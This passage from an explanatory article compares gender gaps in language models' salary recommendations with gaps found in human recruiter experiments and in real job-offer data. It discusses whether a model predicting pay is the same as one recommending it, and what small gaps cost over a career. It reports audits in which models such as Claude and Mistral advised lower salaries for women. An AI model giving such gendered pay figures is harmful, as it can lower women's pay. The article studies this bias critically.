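Honeycutt, Careem and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with the same materials in *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?* (2025). They could not reproduce the original findings on competence, hireability, mentoring and salary. The biases they found consistently favored the woman but were smaller than the original ones. Co-author Lee Jussim's blog post about the results, *REVERSAL* (2025), gives a total of about 1,100 professors at 55 institutions.

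Jussim's post scorns the original study's influence, but the newer study's design limited how much its authors' opinions could affect the results. The journal accepted the plan before they ran the experiments, and two of the four authors had expected the bias against women to reappear in a weaker form. Attitudes among professors may have changed since 2012, but the newer, larger study is the better comparison for current models, so the 12% gap shouldn't be the human benchmark.

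Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre (2026) ran the study closest in design to a model audit, *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities*. In 2024 they hired 493 recruiters and human-resources professionals to advise a software company on pay. Each evaluated 16 engineers, whose résumés carried randomly chosen male or female names. Across 7,749 evaluations, participants recommended $433 less for women than for men with the same résumé, a gap of 0.3% (p = 0.09). The margin of error is about $500, so a gap as large as 1% is very unlikely under these conditions.

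The conditions probably kept the gap small, though. The recruiters knew that the company had informally offered every candidate $130,000 and that the job's range was $115,000 to $155,000. They also saw each candidate's counteroffer. When a model has to set a salary from a résumé alone, its figures for women and men can differ much more.

The recruiters treated women and men less equally in decisions other than salary. When candidates asked for more than the top of the range, the recommended salary rose by over $14,000 for both women and men. But the rejection rate rose by 5.9 percentage points for women and 3.3 for men, and recommendations for a senior position rose by 5.8 points for women and 11.6 for men. Overall, the recruiters rated women slightly higher on teamwork and initiative but recommended marginally lower pay for them. As a group, the models in the MIT experiment did something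 similar.

An earlier experiment gave recruiters more freedom in choosing salaries. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) paid 256 recruiters to evaluate eight software engineers each, and told them only that most people in the role earned between $70,000 and $120,000. When candidates did not disclose their current salary, offers averaged $97,983 for men and $95,058 for women, a gap of 3.0%. Each biography seems to have had the same gender for every recruiter, so other differences between the biographies may account for part of this gap.

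When candidates did disclose a salary, the gap was 9.4%. The researchers had given the women lower current salaries, averaging 92% of the men's, to imitate the real pay gap. On average, recruiters offered 68 cents more for each extra dollar of current salary, which carried much of the old gap into the new job. Model audits usually leave current salary out of the prompt, so they can't show whether a model would do the same.

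### Offers from real employers

Records of real job offers cover far more people, but the women and men in them don't have identical qualifications. Shiya Wang and Adina Sterling studied 738,000 first offers that US employers made between 2017 and 2020, according to Harvard Business Review's *Pay Inequality Starts at the Initial Offer* (2026). Women's offers were 5.5% lower than men's on average after controlling for the job and the applicant's qualifications, and the gap was larger in occupations with stereotypically masculine tasks.

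A press release from Columbia Business School attributes the gap to bias and rules out negotiating skill, because the offers come from a platform where people check how good an offer is before they negotiate. The data don't rule out other explanations. Many employers ask candidates what they want to earn before making an offer, so women's first offers could be lower partly because they named lower figures. The controls may also miss differences that the employers saw.

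*The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) uses data from Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers where candidates posted a résumé and the salary they wanted. Companies then sent bids, stating a salary before any interview, and the site recorded the final offer to anyone hired. Among more than 110,000 candidates, women asked for 6.6% less than men, or 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés. Among candidates with comparable résumés, companies' bids were 2.2% lower for women and final offers were 1.4% lower. The gap in bids disappeared when Roussille also controlled for the salary candidates had asked for.

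The fair comparison also depends on the type of pay. *Firms Believing Women Get Less Means They Do* (Tadjfar and Wang, 2025) compared job offers to MIT graduates within the same employer and occupation. Women were offered smaller signing bonuses and less equity than men, though their base salaries were no lower. An audit that asks a model only for a base salary could miss such a gap.

These are the human results side by side:

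| Study | Who set the pay | What was the same for women and men | How much less women were offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moss-Racusin and colleagues | 127 science professors | The whole application | 12.3% |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | About 1,100 professors | The whole application | No shortfall; biases favored women |
| Agan and colleagues | 256 recruiters | The job, with current salary undisclosed | 3.0% |
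| Chotiputsilp and colleagues | 493 recruiters | The résumé and the company's first offer | 0.3% |
| Wang and Sterling | US employers | Recorded details of job and applicant | 5.5% |
| Roussille | Companies on Hired.com | Recorded details of the résumé | 2.2% in bids, 1.4% in final offers |
| Tadjfar and Wang | Employers of MIT graduates | Employer and occupation | None in base salary |

### Whether models are less biased than people

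The claim that models are less biased than people is correct if the comparison is Wang and Sterling's 5.5% gap, provided that unrecorded differences between the women and men don't account for most of that gap. It is also correct if the comparison is the 12% gap from 2012, but few people should rely on that figure now.

The claim does not hold when the models are compared with the recruiters in the 2026 experiment. Those recruiters had a gap of 0.3%, smaller than the gaps in most of the model audits, although they had a salary range and a first offer to guide them. The models' gaps are about the same as, or slightly smaller than, the 3.0% gap among recruiters with more freedom and the 2.2% gap in bids on Hired.com. The studies differ too much in occupation and method to support a firmer conclusion.

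Salary advice should instead be compared with the gap in what women and men ask for when nobody advises them. On Hired.com, women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, or $3,830 a year less. In the experiment by Born and colleagues, the dollar gap in Llama's advice was less than half the Hired.com gap, while the gap in Claude's was about four times as large as Hired.com's. The comparison is rough because the Hired.com candidates were engineers and the models advised managers. Still, a woman who followed Claude's advice could easily ask for less, relative to men, than she would have on her own.

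Nobody can test the claim for most jobs yet. No comparable experiment has asked people to set salaries for nurses, teachers or consultants, so there is no human gap to compare with Mistral's 11% gap in consulting. Researchers could compare models and recruiters directly by giving the models the same packets the recruiters received, including the salary range and the counteroffers. They could then remove the range for both groups and see whose gap grew more.

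### Predicting a salary and recommending one

A common objection to these audits is that a model may only be predicting real pay. If employers pay women less than men with similar résumés, a lower figure for a woman is the more accurate guess.

For a candidate with résumé r and gender g, the best prediction is the average pay of such people:

prediction = E[pay | r, g]

An employer who asks for a salary recommendation wants to make a fair offer that the candidate will accept, and a candidate who asks for one wants the highest salary she can get without losing the offer. A correct prediction that women will earn $97,000 and men $100,000 doesn't show that an employer should offer those amounts.

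The objection applies to some audits more than others. Keita and colleagues asked their models to estimate a salary, which sounds more like asking for a prediction. The MIT researchers asked a model acting as a hiring manager what salary it would offer, which is a decision.

There is also some evidence against the objection. If the models were predicting real pay gaps, their own gaps should be wider in occupations where women earn much less than men, but Nghiem and colleagues found little sign of this. Their result is inconclusive because they used the unadjusted pay gap in each occupation, and a prediction for a particular résumé should follow the adjusted one. On Hired.com, for example, a model that predicted 2% lower bids for women than for men with the same résumé would have been about right.

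Born and colleagues respond to a version of the objection about preferences rather than pay. Their models ranked flexible hours higher for women and stock options higher for men, and women and men may differ this way on average. They argue that applying group averages to individuals who haven't stated their preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the averages are accurate. They add that preferences partly reflect existing working conditions. In research they cite, the gender difference in preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when the long-term cost in pay was clear.

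The reply applies at least as well to pay, since some women want flexible hours but hardly anyone wants a lower salary for the same work.

Accuracy is also a weak reason for using gender, because it adds so little. Suppose equally many women and men with a certain résumé earn $97,000 and $100,000 on average, and that pay within each group has a standard deviation of $10,000. A model that ignores gender predicts $98,500 for everyone, with a typical error of

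√(10,000² + 1,500²) ≈ $10,112

Using gender reduces a model's typical error by about 1%, to $10,000. But the model then predicts a salary $3,000 lower for every woman than for every man, although about 38% of the women earn more than the average man.

Human employers could also excuse lower offers to women by saying that other companies would offer them less. Recruiters in the experiment by Agan and colleagues estimated what other companies would offer. For candidates who didn't disclose a salary, the median estimate averaged $96,127 for men and $93,465 for women, a gap of 2.8%, almost the same as the gap in the recruiters' own offers. If every company offers women less because it expects the others to, the companies will make their own prediction accurate. Models could help keep women's offers lower if employers follow their figures and later models learn from the resulting salaries.

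Real job offers don't always fit the theory that employers use group averages to fill in what they don't know about a candidate. The theory predicts wider gender gaps when employers know less, but *On the Basis of Leverage* (2026), which uses more than 700,000 US offers, found that the gaps narrowed when employers could no longer see candidates' past salaries.

The fair comparison is hardest to choose when a model advises a woman who may be punished for asking for more. Chotiputsilp and colleagues estimate from the recruiters' responses that the best counteroffer is 11% to 12% above the first offer for a woman and 20% to 30% above it for a man. With a first offer of $130,000, that is about $145,000 for her and at least $156,000 for him. Advice to ask for 7% less than a man could therefore be in her interest.

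But the best advice seems to depend on the stage of hiring. The recruiters were responding to counteroffers made after the company had named a figure. When women on Hired.com began asking for more at the outset, companies did not send them fewer bids. A model's answer could include the possible penalty, so that a woman could decide whether to risk it. If the answer is only a lower number, she can't know whether a penalty was the reason, or whether there was a reason.

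### What a small gap can cost

A gap of 2% on a salary of $80,000 is $1,600 a year. If pay grows by 3% a year and the gap stays at 2%, the loss over 30 years is

$1,600 × (1.03³⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $76,000

If pay didn't grow, the loss would be $48,000. Discounting future pay by 3% a year also gives $48,000, so that is a fairer figure in today's money.

The calculation assumes that the first gap never closes. As Born and colleagues point out, percentage raises preserve the gap while the woman stays with one employer, but it may not persist when she changes jobs. If she changes employer every five years and 68% of the shortfall carries over each time, as with the recruiters' response to disclosed salaries, the total loss is about $30,000. If her second employer ignores her old salary, the loss is about $8,500. But the gap could return each time if she or each new employer consults the same model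 before every move.

### From a suggested figure to actual pay

No published study seems to have traced a language model's salary suggestion to the pay someone received. The audits end with the model's answer.

The nearest evidence comes from a change Hired.com made in mid-2018. Until then, candidates typed the salary they wanted into an empty box. The site then began pre-filling the box for software engineers in San Francisco with the median bid over the past 12 months for people with the same job title, location and experience, though candidates could still change the number. Roussille found that the gender gaps in salaries requested, bids and final offers fell to zero, mainly because women asked for more. Women did not become less likely to receive a final offer.

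So showing candidates a salary figure can change what they earn, at least where employers see the salary a candidate asks for before they bid. The evidence comes from one occupation in one city, and it compares candidates before and after the change, without random assignment. The site also showed similar women and men the same figure, based on real bids. A chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women could have the opposite effect, but people may trust it less than they trusted the site, and an employer may never learn what it suggested.

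On the site, the adjusted gender gap was 2.9% in requested salaries and 1.4% in final offers, about half as large. If a gap in a chatbot's advice also shrank by half, a 2% gap in suggested salaries would lower women's pay by about 1%, or $800 a year on a salary of $80,000. This is a rough guess, but a trial could measure the effect by randomly giving job seekers advice from a model that has or hasn't been told their gender, and recording the salaries they end up with.
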